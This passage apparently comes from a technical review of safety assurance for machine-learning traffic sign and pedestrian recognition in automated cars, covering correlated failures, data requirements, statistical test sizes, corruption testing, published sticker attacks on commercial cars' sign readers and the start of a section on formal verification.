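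The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and for the "30" sign they are not. At roadworks on a country road with a normal limit of 80, for example, the map still holds 80 because nobody has entered the temporary limit. The sign stands low and is splashed with mud, so the camera misreads it more often, and the monitor has had little exposure to such signs. If 2% of all "30" signs are at roadworks, and the failure rates there are 5% for the camera, 90% for the map and 30% for the monitor, the averages over all signs can still be 1%, 2% and 10%, so every component passes its test. But roadworks alone then produce 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.00027 false adoptions per sign, more than 13 times the target for the whole car.

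Adding a second neural network helps less than it would if the two networks failed independently. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) derive the chance that two equally good networks fail together as roughly *ρp* + *p*², where *p* is the failure rate of each and *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. They trained pairs of networks on handwritten letters and measured a correlation of 0.71. Using different architectures made almost no difference, but training the two networks on separate images lowered the correlation to about 0.58. If *p* is 1%, two independent networks would fail together on 1 image in 10,000, while two networks with a correlation of 0.58 would fail together on about 59.

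The exact figures come from small networks and simple pictures, so they will not carry over to cars, but the formula does. It shows that the correlation has to be about as small as *p* for redundancy to give its full benefit. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving such a low correlation takes about as much data as testing the complete system directly.

Different types of sensor should help more than different networks. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) bases its safety argument on the assumption that sensor errors are approximately independent, because checking safety without it would take more than a billion hours of driving. The assumption is more plausible for a camera and a radar than for two cameras, but a radar cannot read a printed number. Faults can also arise before the sensor data are combined, such as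 the frozen image described in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In a sign reader, the classifier and the monitor would both receive that image and might both accept it as valid.

Engineers can treat a known shared cause separately. Werling and colleagues split their data by the common cause and estimate the failure rates within each part. For the sign reader, this means a separate target for roadworks, where the map contributes almost nothing. If the camera and the monitor cannot meet that target alone, the designers can make the car slow down whenever it detects roadworks, regardless of what the sign shows. The calculation still ignores causes that nobody has thought of.

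ISO 26262 allows two ASIL B components to fulfil an ASIL D requirement together if they are sufficiently independent and each can fulfil the requirement alone. Werling and colleagues point out that a perception channel that occasionally fails does not meet the second condition. Each channel in their design therefore keeps the full rating, even though the voting protects the car from errors in any single channel.

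### From a pedestrian crossing to a trained network

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, carried a requirement all the way from the vehicle to the training images. They began with a car in a British town that must stop if a pedestrian is on a crossing. The design domain covers daylight and variable weather. From this they derived three performance requirements for the component that detects pedestrians:

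- at 50 metres from the crossing, it must identify the pedestrians on or within a metre of the crossing;
- it must not miss a pedestrian in more than one frame in five;
- it must place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position.

The justification for each number comes from the rest of the vehicle. The next component ignores changes that last a single frame, so an occasional miss does no harm. The 50 metres are based on the distance a car at 60 km/h needs to stop comfortably, slowing by 20 km/h per second.

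At the rate used in that last calculation, braking takes three seconds and 25 metres. The other 25 metres would cover 1.5 seconds of detection and decision, a sensible allowance that the paper does not mention. The rule about one frame in five is also ambiguous because it does not specify the length of the sequence. Over two seconds of video at 30 frames a second, a detector could miss a pedestrian in 12 consecutive frames and still comply. A reviewer can find such gaps because the requirements are explicit.

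The last two requirements concern robustness. The detector must perform as required in every situation within the design domain, and it must cope with defined failures elsewhere in the system, such as a scratched lens.

A similar derivation works for signs. A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes gently, at 2 m/s², must start braking about 31 metres before a "30" sign to pass it at 30 km/h. Waiting for ten identical readings at 25 images a second adds almost 6 metres, so the classifier has to read the sign reliably from about 37 metres. At that distance, a sign 60 centimetres across is about 23 pixels wide in a typical camera's image, assuming a focal length of 1,400 pixels. Testers and data collectors then know which image size matters.

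### Can anyone specify a legible sign?

A common objection to setting such requirements is that nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like in every posture, costume and wheelchair, or exactly when a faded sign stops being legible. If the classifier fails on a faded "30" sign, the developers can always reply that the sign was not legible. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Perception Functions* (Burton, Hellert and colleagues, 2022) describes a "semantic gap" between what society expects of the vehicle and the technical requirements engineers manage to write.

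One approach is to specify the limits of the task rather than describe the object. Burton and colleagues suggest a kind of contract, in which the component guarantees a certain performance as long as stated assumptions hold. For signs, the assumptions might be that the image is at least 23 pixels wide, that no more than a quarter of the sign is hidden, and that the lens is clean. Other parts of the vehicle then have to detect when an assumption fails and switch to a fallback. The design depends on detecting these failures reliably, but a camera cannot easily measure how much of a sign is hidden before it has recognised the sign.

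A team could also let drivers decide, by defining a sign as legible if 95 out of 100 drivers read it correctly from the same images. This takes the decision away from the developers, and the GTSRB organisers have already shown that such comparisons are practical. However, the approach is expensive, and drivers can judge only the images that someone has collected.

Working backwards from unsafe actions also helps. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) reports a method based on STPA, a technique in which analysts ask which control actions would be unsafe and what could cause them. They then link the triggering conditions to required properties of the learned component. For the sign reader, the unsafe action is speeding up near pedestrians, which analysts can identify without defining every possible "30" sign.

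The objection is correct that no list of requirements will cover every sign and every pedestrian. But testers need requirements that a classifier can clearly fail, and the replies are good enough to provide them. For the cases these requirements leave out, the developers have to show that their images represent the signs the car will encounter.

### What the images must contain

ISO/PAS 8800 calls for requirements on the data as well as on the model. Gauerhof and colleagues grouped their data requirements under relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. They then assessed JAAD, a public collection of dashcam videos drawn from 240 hours of driving in North America and Eastern Europe, and found that it did not meet most of the requirements.

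Relevant images show what the car will meet, taken with a similar camera in a similar position. The cameras used for JAAD were close enough, but the videos contained no British pelican crossings and nobody with an umbrella. Traffic signs also vary between countries, sometimes in ways the image doesn't show. A British "30" sign looks much like a German one but means 30 miles per hour (48 km/h) rather than 30 km/h. The car can therefore adopt the wrong speed even if its classifier reads the sign correctly, so the requirement has to cover the country as well as the sign's appearance. Merged collections, such as the 454 classes assembled by Zhao and colleagues, help with unfamiliar designs but don't resolve this difference in units.

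Completeness means that the data cover the whole design domain. JAAD included snow but no fog, and most pedestrians were much closer than the required 50 metres. The network that Gauerhof and colleagues trained on JAAD had an average miss rate of 29% for pedestrians taller than 50 pixels and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. A weakness of their five completeness requirements is that each calls for a "sufficient" range of something, such as weather or distance, without specifying how much is sufficient.

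A team could replace "sufficient" with a table of conditions and a minimum number of signs for each cell. Five kinds of light, four of weather, three distances and three degrees of dirt make 180 combinations, or 7,740 cells for the 43 classes. Even if each of the 421 physical signs in the GTSRB test set filled three cells, one for each distance, more than 80% of the table would be empty.

Varying one condition at a time can miss dangerous combinations. Werling and colleagues constructed an example in which the angle of another vehicle had no effect on a sensor at low speed but a large effect at high speed. A hundred experiments that changed one factor at a time did not reveal this, while 96 experiments that covered all 16 combinations of four factors did. For traffic signs, low sun and dirt may each be harmless alone but together make the digits unreadable.

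Balance means that no relevant class or feature is badly under-represented. This is sensible for training, because a network learns little about signs that rarely appear in its data. For testing, equal numbers per class give a misleading overall accuracy, since some signs are far more common on the road than others. Developers should report the error rate for each class and then weight it by how often the car meets that class. GTSRB left out rare classes, which was reasonable for a competition, but a car will still encounter those signs, so developers need to collect examples of them deliberately.

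Accurate labels matter for training and evaluating the model. Gauerhof and colleagues require that the box around a pedestrian include the whole body and be at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension. They could not establish how the creators of the JAAD dataset had checked their boxes. An annotator who labels all 30 images of an approach to a speed limit sign at once, and types 80 instead of 30 as the limit, mislabels every image. Having two people label the images independently would catch most such mistakes.

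Artificial images can fill some of the gaps. Developers can add fog to a photograph, hide part of a pedestrian or render a newly introduced sign, as Sielemann and colleagues did for German signs. Gauerhof and colleagues accept this as a partial solution if the images are very close to real ones, but they prefer to film real examples of missing types of crossing. Artificial images are most useful in training, where a poor image does little harm because tests on real images will show whether it helped. They are weaker as test evidence because the team would first have to show that the classifier makes the same errors on rendered signs as on photographs of the same signs.

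Companies now do much more than download a benchmark dataset. According to Werling and colleagues, BMW's framework uses data from customers' cars to estimate how often each scenario occurs. Those cars carry older sensors, so a smaller development fleet records how the new ones perform. Drivers also re-enact rare situations on a test track. The engineers keep the raw recordings and run each new software version on them. Researchers often still rely on old data. For example, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, train the sign classifier for their simulated platoon on GTSRB.

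A dataset also changes over the life of the car, as new sign designs appear, the manufacturer replaces the camera and drivers report misreadings. The team has to add images, repeat the check against the data requirements and record which version of the dataset each classifier was trained on. Once developers have studied the failures on a test set and retrained the network to remove them, good results on that set are much weaker evidence that the network works, and the team needs new test images.

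### Thirty pictures of one sign

Randomly splitting images cut from video can put pictures of the same object in both the training and test sets. In GTSRB, each physical sign contributes about 30 images from a single approach. If a developer shuffles the 39,209 training images and sets aside a fifth for testing, then for each test image, about 23 of the other 29 pictures of the same sign remain in the training set. The network has already seen the same scratch, branch and light, so it can get the answer right without having learned to read the digits on a new sign.

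Boursinos and Koutsoukos tested one network on a random tenth of the individual frames and on a tenth of the complete sequences, both held back from training. The network misclassified 1.4% of the random frames and 5.2% of the images in the unseen sequences. They attribute the difference to images within a sequence being related and to the low resolution of the early frames. But a random selection should include low-resolution early frames too, so resolution probably explains little of the gap. Near-copies of the random frames in the training data are a more likely cause.

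The remedy is to split the images by sign. The file name of each GTSRB training image includes a track number, which identifies the car's approach to a sign. The developer groups the images by class and track and assigns a fifth of the tracks in each class to the test part. A program should then confirm that no track appears in both parts. Artificial variants of an image must stay in the same part as the original. A team that uses its own recordings is safer splitting them by route or town, because the car may have passed the same sign on several days.

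A correct split removes the near-copies from training, but the test images are still not independent of each other. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If each sign supplies *m* images and *r* is the correlation between errors on images of the same sign, *n* images are worth only about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. If the errors were unrelated, the official GTSRB test set would be worth its full 12,630 images. At a correlation of 0.1 it is worth about 3,200, and at 0.5 about 800. If the classifier always gets either all or none of the images of a sign right, only the 421 signs count.

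The numbers for a single class are much smaller. The 450 test images of the "60" sign show only about 15 physical signs, so the 15 misread images reported by Aslansefat and colleagues could all show the same sign. This sample is too small to check a requirement that the camera misread at most 1% of "60" signs, because a classifier that misreads 10% of signs would still have about a 20% chance of reading all 15 correctly.

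## Testing whether the error rate is low enough

A requirement such as "at most one misreading in 50,000 signs" treats the classifier's errors as a matter of chance. A trained network is fixed software, and if it misreads an image once, it will misread that image every time. The chance lies in which images the car meets, since the next stop sign may be clean or half hidden by a van. The classifier's failure probability is the share of these images that it misreads, with each kind of image counted as often as it occurs. This probability depends on the roads as well as the network, so the same classifier can have different error rates in Bavaria and Brittany.

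Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* that this view suits learned components especially well, because some faults will almost certainly remain after development and there are good techniques for estimating how often the inputs will trigger them. Their running example is a car that must stop at stop signs.

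### Counting misses in 100,000 images

The dangerous error is an unflagged miss, in which the component reports no stop sign and gives no warning that it might be wrong. Kläs and colleagues set an illustrative target of less than 0.002 for the probability of such a miss, at a confidence level of 0.9999. They assume a test set of 100,000 images from public roads in Germany. Every image shows a stop sign, because an image without one cannot produce a miss.

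If the true miss rate were exactly 0.002, the test would produce 200 misses on average, but a lucky sample might contain only 180. The binomial distribution gives the probability of each outcome. For *n* images and a miss rate *p*, it is

P(exactly *j* misses) = (*n* choose *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*)

Adding these probabilities from zero misses up to a given number gives the chance of getting that many misses or fewer. With *p* = 0.002, this chance stays below one in 10,000 for up to 148 misses, so 148 is the most misses allowed for a pass.

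The confidence level describes the test procedure. A classifier that violates the target would pass less than once in 10,000 such tests. This does not mean that a classifier that passed has a 99.99% chance of being good enough. Requiring such high confidence can also cause good classifiers to fail. A classifier with a true miss rate of 0.0015 comfortably meets the target, but it will average 150 misses and fail about half the time. Lowering the confidence level to 95% would raise the pass mark to about 176 misses.

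### Use abroad, monitors and wrong labels

This result holds only inside the operational design domain. A driver may cross into France, or Germany may introduce a new design of stop sign. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the domain, so Kläs and colleagues assume the worst, that the classifier misses every stop sign there. Let p_test be the upper bound on the miss rate from the test and p_out the probability that the car is using the classifier outside the domain. Then

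P(unflagged miss) ≤ p_test × (1 − p_out) + p_out = p_test + p_out − p_test × p_out

In the example, p_out is 0.0005, or one use in 2,000 outside the domain, an estimate based on where the fleet has driven and how often signs have changed. To meet the target of 0.002, p_test can be at most (0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005), or about 0.0015. The binomial calculation then allows at most 106 misses in 100,000 images, over a quarter fewer than if p_out were zero. Kläs and colleagues let p_out grow over time, as signs and streets change. Once it reaches 0.002, the system can't meet the target even with no misses in the test.

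A run-time monitor works in the team's favour, because the car can slow down when the monitor flags a doubtful output. Suppose it flags 85 of 200 misses. That is 42.5%, but with so few cases the lower bound at the same confidence level is only about 0.30. With this bound as p_detect, the formula becomes

P(unflagged miss) ≤ p_test × (1 − p_out − p_detect) + p_out

and the limit on p_test rises to about 0.0021. The team can also reduce the last term by detecting that the car has left the domain. Kläs and colleagues doubt that anyone can justify a detection rate for general detectors of unfamiliar images, again because no representative sample of such images exists. They do accept a figure for a satellite position check. If half of the uses outside the domain happen abroad and the check catches 99% of those, p_out shrinks by 49.5% and the limit on p_test rises to about 0.0025.

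The numbers for the monitor are not quite consistent with these limits. A classifier with 200 misses in 100,000 images has an upper bound of about 0.0026, which exceeds even the loosest of them. A classifier that passes has fewer misses on which to measure the monitor, so the team would need a separate, larger collection of misses.

Kläs and colleagues again assume the worst about wrong labels, that every one hides a miss, because images that are hard for people to label are often hard for the network too. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, the team has to add 0.001 to the test result. In the first calculation, this lowers the number of misses allowed from 149 to 64. Halving the share of wrong labels helps as much as eliminating all use outside the domain, so checking labels can be an easy way to pass.

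The table gives the limits from Kläs and colleagues, with approximate numbers of permitted misses from the same binomial calculation.

| Evidence counted so far | Limit on test rate, perfect labels | Misses allowed in 100,000 | Limit with 0.1% wrong labels | Misses allowed in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test result only | 0.0020 | 149 | 0.0010 | 64 |
| Plus use outside the domain | 0.0015 | 106 | 0.0005 | 25 |
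| Plus monitor for misses | 0.0021 | 160 | 0.0011 | 75 |
| Plus position check | 0.0025 | 190 | 0.0015 | 105 |

The miss rate comes from counting, but p_out rests partly on expert judgement. An assessor who doubts that judgement can vary p_out and see how much the limit changes. For example, doubling p_out to 0.001 lowers the limit in the second row from 0.0015 to 0.0010.

### From frames to signs

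The binomial calculation treats the 100,000 images as independent, which is wrong if they are frames of the same signs. Suppose a sign is legible from 60 metres away. A car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) has 2.4 seconds to read it, and a camera taking 15 frames a second captures 36 frames in that time. Suppose the classifier misreads 2% of frames and the car adopts the classification given to the majority of frames.

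If the errors are independent, the probability that at least half of the 36 frames are wrong is less than one in a billion billion. If they are fully correlated, so that the classifier misreads either every frame of a sign or none, voting doesn't help and the car misreads 2% of signs, ten times the target of 0.002. In the worst case, the errors all fall on signs with exactly 19 wrong frames, just enough to make the majority wrong, and the car misreads 3.8% of signs.

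Real errors are much closer to the correlated case. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, took sequences of signs from GTSRB and added artificial rain, darkness, dirt and other defects, mostly keeping the conditions constant within a sequence. Their classifier misread 7.89% of single images and, after a majority vote over ten frames, 3.69% of the signs. If errors had occurred independently at the single-image rate, the vote would have misread fewer than one sign in a thousand. They explain that conditions such as haze change little during an approach, so the classifier keeps making the same mistake.

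Correlated frames also make the test set provide less evidence, as with GTSRB. With 36 frames per sign, 100,000 frames show only about 2,800 different signs. If errors are fully correlated within a sign, even a perfect score on these signs does not establish a miss rate below 0.002 at a confidence of 0.9999, which would require about 4,600 signs without a miss.

The better method is to run the detector, classifier and tracker on each complete approach and score the final decision once. Correlation between frames within an approach then doesn't matter. Separate approaches can still share causes of error, such as the evening sun, and the team has to keep the test signs apart from the training signs, as described earlier. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider independence between successive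 decisions "only approximate, at best" and recommend checking how much a claim depends on that assumption.

An error rate of 0.002 per sign, even if proven, is not very low. A car that passes ten stop signs a day would miss one without a warning about every 50 days, and a fleet of 100,000 such cars would miss 2,000 a day. Most of these misses would do no harm, because the map may show the junction or no other vehicle may be coming, but the car's safety would depend heavily on those other protections.

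### How far the cars would have to drive

For much rarer failures, the team can hope for a test without any. The number of trials it then needs is

*n* ≥ −ln(*α*) / *p*

where *p* is the rate to be ruled out and *α* is the accepted risk of passing a system that is too bad. At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the test must be three times as long as the average interval between failures at the permitted rate. Ruling out one misreading in 50,000 signs takes 150,000 signs without an error.

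Germany had about one road death per 250 million kilometres driven in 2019. From this figure, Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that automated cars would have to drive 750 million kilometres without a death to show at 95% confidence that they are no worse, and 7.5 billion to show that they are ten times better.

Gottschalk and colleagues also estimated the cost of testing the perception component on labelled images from such drives. In their best case, one frame is labelled every ten metres, or 25 billion frames per 250 million kilometres. They multiply this by three for statistical confidence, by ten because people will expect machines to be safer than human drivers, and by two because they allow perception to cause only half of the permitted deaths. Labelling the resulting 1.5 trillion frames at five minutes each and the German minimum wage would cost 1.16 trillion euros, a third of the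 country's economic output in 2019. They suggest that a strong neural network could do much of the labelling, but its mistakes would then become errors in the labels.

In *Driving to Safety*, the best-known version of this argument, Kalra and Paddock of the American research institute RAND calculated that cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability. They concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence before release, because the fleets of the time would need tens or hundreds of years to drive that far.

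Fleets have since grown. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Fifty million of those miles came in the last three months, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). The total is still too small to analyse fatal crashes separately, but plenty for more common events. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had. Clubic also describes a study by an American insurers' institute, which found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over 50 million earlier miles.

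Those results are strong evidence about robotaxis on American city streets. They don't solve the problem for a carmaker with a new sign reader, because Waymo collected them after putting the cars into service. They also cover the whole vehicle, so its other sensors and maps may hide many classifier errors.

Software updates make the problem worse. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test miles support a reliability claim only if the cars drove them with the same version of the software. A manufacturer that retrains its classifier every three months would have to restart the count each time, unless it can show that the new version is at least as good as the old one.

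The logs must also be detailed enough to distinguish false alarms from missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that logs that record each failure of a monitor without this distinction can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. For a sign reader, each log entry should therefore record both the true limit and the reading.

### Counting what the team knew before the test

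One reply to the mileage argument is that no team starts from complete ignorance. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference to combine road tests with confidence from earlier evidence. An assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method fills in everything else in the way least favourable to the claim.

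Suppose the team wants to show that the car misreads no more than one sign in 50,000. Before the test, an assessor is 90% sure that the true rate is at most a hundredth of that. The least favourable assumption puts the remaining 10% just above the limit. Each correctly read sign then shifts belief slightly towards the better rate. After *n* signs without an error, the odds that the car meets the target are at least

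(0.9 / 0.1) × exp(*n* × (*p* − *p* / 100))

where *p* is one in 50,000. The odds have to reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, which takes about 38,000 signs instead of 150,000. With an initial confidence of only 50%, the car would need about 149,000, so the earlier evidence would save almost nothing.

The saving therefore depends on how well the initial 90% is justified. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, argues that nobody develops a vehicle without precautions that justify some confidence, but that strong claims remain hard to prove. Design reviews and a long record with similar products might justify 90% for a conventional braking controller. It is much harder to say what would justify it for a newly trained network, which nobody can review in that way.

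Bayesian methods help even less when the test does produce failures. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) compares several of them with the classical calculation for a case with 43 deaths during testing. The classical method requires about five billion test miles, and the Bayesian methods also require a prohibitive number.

### Redundant sensors as a way to test less

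A team can also divide the target error rate among components, as described earlier, and test each one separately. With two independent components, each can have an error rate as high as the square root of the target. For a target of one error in 50,000 signs, that is about one in 224. Each component then needs to classify only about 825 signs without an error, even after the team splits the 5% risk of a wrong conclusion between the two tests. By the same reasoning, Gottschalk and colleagues reduced the number of frames they needed from 1.5 trillion to 52 million with two independent systems and to about 1.5 million with three.

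But if the failures of the two systems have a correlation of just 0.01, the requirement rises from 52 million frames back to 37 billion. The ordinary networks described earlier had correlations above 0.5, so Gottschalk and colleagues tried to train two networks to make different mistakes. The correlation fell below 0.3, but average accuracy dropped from 91% to about 72%.

Giving the networks different inputs worked better. When five networks each saw the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the average correlation was about 0.25 without any special training. Even the lowest correlation in the experiments would reduce the data requirement by a factor of ten at most. A camera and a radar may be less correlated than these networks, but the team would have to prove it, which would take as much data as the original requirement. Redundancy is still worth having, but it doesn't justify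 skipping most of the test.

### Whether the test set represents the road

All of these calculations assume that the test set represents conditions on the road, and critics object that no test set does. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) shows how measured accuracy depends on the mix of test cases, using a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. In Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs, it would be 90.7%.

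Both could have found the right answer by weighting their results by how common cats and dogs are. Wiesbrock proposes doing this for an entire operational design domain. Engineers divide the domain into classes of situations, estimate how often each occurs, and describe how they depend on one another, such as snow being more likely in winter. They can then draw test cases in realistic proportions or reweight old results. They should keep dividing a class until the failure rate is roughly the same throughout it. Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly possible systematically, but argues that a rough model of the road is better than none.

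An average with the right weights can still hide a dangerous situation. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested a current object detector on 10,000 driving images. Over all conditions, it found 65% of the nearly 25,000 people in the images, and the large sample makes that figure look very certain. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found 5 out of 22 people, so the true rate there could be anywhere from about 8% to 45%. Herd and colleagues therefore keep a separate estimate and uncertainty for each situation, and combine them according to how often each situation occurs.

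In their experiment, the combined estimate was the same 65%, because the frequencies came from the same images as the results. Its uncertainty was about 21 times larger, which is more realistic. To correct a biased test set, the frequencies must come from elsewhere, such as weather records or fleet data. Each result must also be assigned to the right situation. When Herd and colleagues deliberately moved some clear-day results into the small fog group, the detector soon looked much better in fog than it was.

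Weighting cannot help with situations that nobody has listed. The calculation by Kläs and colleagues could include them in p_out, where it assumes that the classifier always fails. This is cautious, but someone still has to estimate how common these situations are.

A representative sample is an inefficient way to test rare situations that are on the list. If one sign in 2,000 appears in fog at dawn, a random sample of 100,000 signs contains about 50 of them. That is enough to notice a classifier that fails most of the time, but showing that the miss rate in those conditions is below 0.002 takes about 1,500 such signs without a miss, even at 95% confidence. A random sample would need about three million signs to include that many, so testers have to seek out or create bad conditions and weight the results afterwards.

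## Testing against bad weather, damaged signs and tampering

Testers can create rare conditions most cheaply by editing pictures of signs, for example by adding artificial fog. They can also put stickers on a real sign and drive a car past it, or use mathematics to check every small change to a picture at once. All three methods can reveal errors that an ordinary test set misses, but they support very different claims.

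### Adding fog, blur and dirt in steps

A corruption test degrades images step by step and measures the classifier's accuracy at each step. CURE-TSR, a public collection of about 2.2 million sign images, has 12 kinds of degradation, including blur, noise, weather and partial cover, each at five levels of severity. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) compares training methods on CURE-TSR's snow and rain images, with 3,334 test images per level. It reports accuracy and calibration error, the average gap between the classifier's confidence scores and how often it is right.

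The five levels are usually just settings of the editing program. Level 3 snow need not be as hard to see through as level 3 fog, and neither corresponds to any particular weather. For fog, a team can do better, because contrast falls exponentially with distance. If visibility *V* is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, the share left at distance *d* is about

exp(−3 × *d* / *V*)

In the earlier example, the car had to read a "30" sign from about 37 metres. At that distance, a third of the sign's contrast remains when visibility is 100 metres, and only a ninth when it is 50 metres. Engineers can write a visibility level in metres directly into the operational design domain.

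The team also has to decide what level of severity the classifier must handle. The limit can be what a driver can still read, as in the earlier definition of a legible sign. The title of *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022), a paper on reliability requirements for machine vision, suggests the same rule. Beyond that limit, the software should reject the image instead of classifying it.

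### Does artificial fog predict failures in real fog?

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compared how well each of several models did on artificially degraded images and on real photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and at night. The models, all trained on clear images, label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on, rather than classifying signs. The study used level 3 artificial degradation throughout, because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong.

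| Artificial condition | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial snow worked well even though it looks different from real snow to a person. Artificial fog was a poor guide to real fog, and artificial frost was a better one. The weak result for night is less surprising, because the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter.

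Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models. That is fair for the average, but a correlation across models shows only that models that do well on artificial corruptions tend to do well on real ones. A carmaker with a single classifier needs to know that classifier's error rate in real fog, which could be far higher than in artificial fog even if the correlation were perfect.

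The artificial images also need more than realistic colours. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) supports its simulated weather by showing that the pixel values are distributed similarly to those in real bad-weather images. But shuffling the pixels in an image of a "60" sign would make the sign unreadable without changing this distribution.

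Real images can sometimes replace the artificial ones. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes an experiment that separated dark from bright images in the ten largest GTSRB classes. Ordinary classifiers trained on the dark images classified only about half of the bright ones correctly. Training them on artificially brightened versions as well improved their accuracy by 10 to 20%. The text describes the dark images as taken at night, but the benchmark's organisers recorded by day, so ordinary differences in daylight were enough to lower the accuracy.

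### A network designed to ignore the light

Some researchers try to build resistance to such changes into the network. In *Uncertainty-Aware Decomposed Hybrid Networks*, Ditzel, Jaziri and colleagues (2025) convert each image into two simpler ones before passing them to a network. One keeps only the proportions of red, green and blue. A pixel with values of 120, 40 and 40 is 60% red, and it is still 60% red when the light halves and the values fall to 60, 20 and 20. The other records only whether each pixel is brighter or darker than its neighbours, which preserves edges and digits. A confidence map can give less weight to pixels where camera noise would dominate the result, such as grey areas in the colour image.

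This did not help on the full GTSRB data. An ordinary network averaged 98.6% over five training runs, compared with 98.2% for the best combination of the two converted images. The colour image alone gave 90.1%, and adding the confidence map lowered that to 69.0%. The map gives little weight to colourless areas, such as the black-on-white digits of speed limit signs.

The design did help when training images were scarce. With at most five per class, the combination with a confidence map for colour reached 79.8%, against 76.2% for the ordinary network. With ten, it reached 90.7% against 88.6%, but with 50 the ordinary network had caught up.

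Ditzel and colleagues argue that their design is more robust, but they measured accuracy only on the normal test images. A corruption test with several levels of darkness would check this directly. Too much light could still make the design fail, because an overexposed pixel reaches the maximum in all three colours and turns white, as happened to the yellow priority sign in GTSRB.

### Stickers on signs and the cars that ignored them

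Someone who alters a sign on purpose can look for the change that most confuses a network. Three studies from 2018, 2019 and 2022 used printed stickers or posters to hide signs from research models, with success rates of 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%. Other studies used shadows or reflected infrared light. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system.

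It was unclear whether such results applied to cars in general. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from popular brands. Two recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, giving five combinations of car and sign. The researchers reproduced the three sticker methods, using each of two publicly available networks to design the stickers because manufacturers keep their own networks secret. They ran each of the 30 resulting tests three times, on the roof of a car park, in sunshine and at 5 miles per hour (8 km/h). An attack counted as successful only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

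Stickers hid the sign in 2 of the 30 tests (6.67%), whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% on research models not used to design the stickers. Both successes involved the stop sign and the same car, which missed the sign in all three runs. One of the successful methods had worked less than 20% of the time on research models not used in its design, so the car was more vulnerable to it than those models were. A failed test does not show that a sticker never works, because one that works half the time will still fail three times in a row in one case out of eight.

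Wang and colleagues found that one reason for the low success rate is that some cars keep a detected sign in memory. They showed a sign to each of four stationary cars for a second or more, removed it, and drove the car past the spot a minute later. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. A sticker meant to hide a sign from such a car therefore has to work during the whole approach, while one meant to make a false sign appear has to work only once.

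Suppose the approach consists of *m* stretches, each long enough for the car to register a sign, and the alteration works with probability *f* in each. Then

P(real sign stays hidden) = *f*^*m*

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*

With *f* = 0.5 and five stretches, the first probability is 3% and the second is 97%, but a laboratory test that averages over frames would give 50% for both.

These formulas assume that the stretches are independent, which is as doubtful here as it was for the frames of one sign. If a sticker works either throughout the approach or not at all, both probabilities stay at 50%. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six stickers, while the car that missed the stop sign had it. The researchers could not look inside the systems to find the other reasons.

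The prediction about false signs has some support. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports tests on two commercial cars in which specially designed images made a false 5 km/h limit or "children crossing" sign appear on the display in 97% of drives. A driver may ignore a 5 km/h limit on a main road, but a car that obeys it will brake hard. The same memory can also preserve an accidental error, such as a sign misread from far away, where errors are most common.

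### Proving that no small change matters

A classifier that correctly reads a hundred altered signs in a road test may still misread the next one. Formal verification can cover infinitely many changes, provided that someone can define them mathematically. It is usually used to prove that, for one image and a bound *ε*, the classifier outputs the same class however the pixels change, as long as no pixel changes by more than *ε*.

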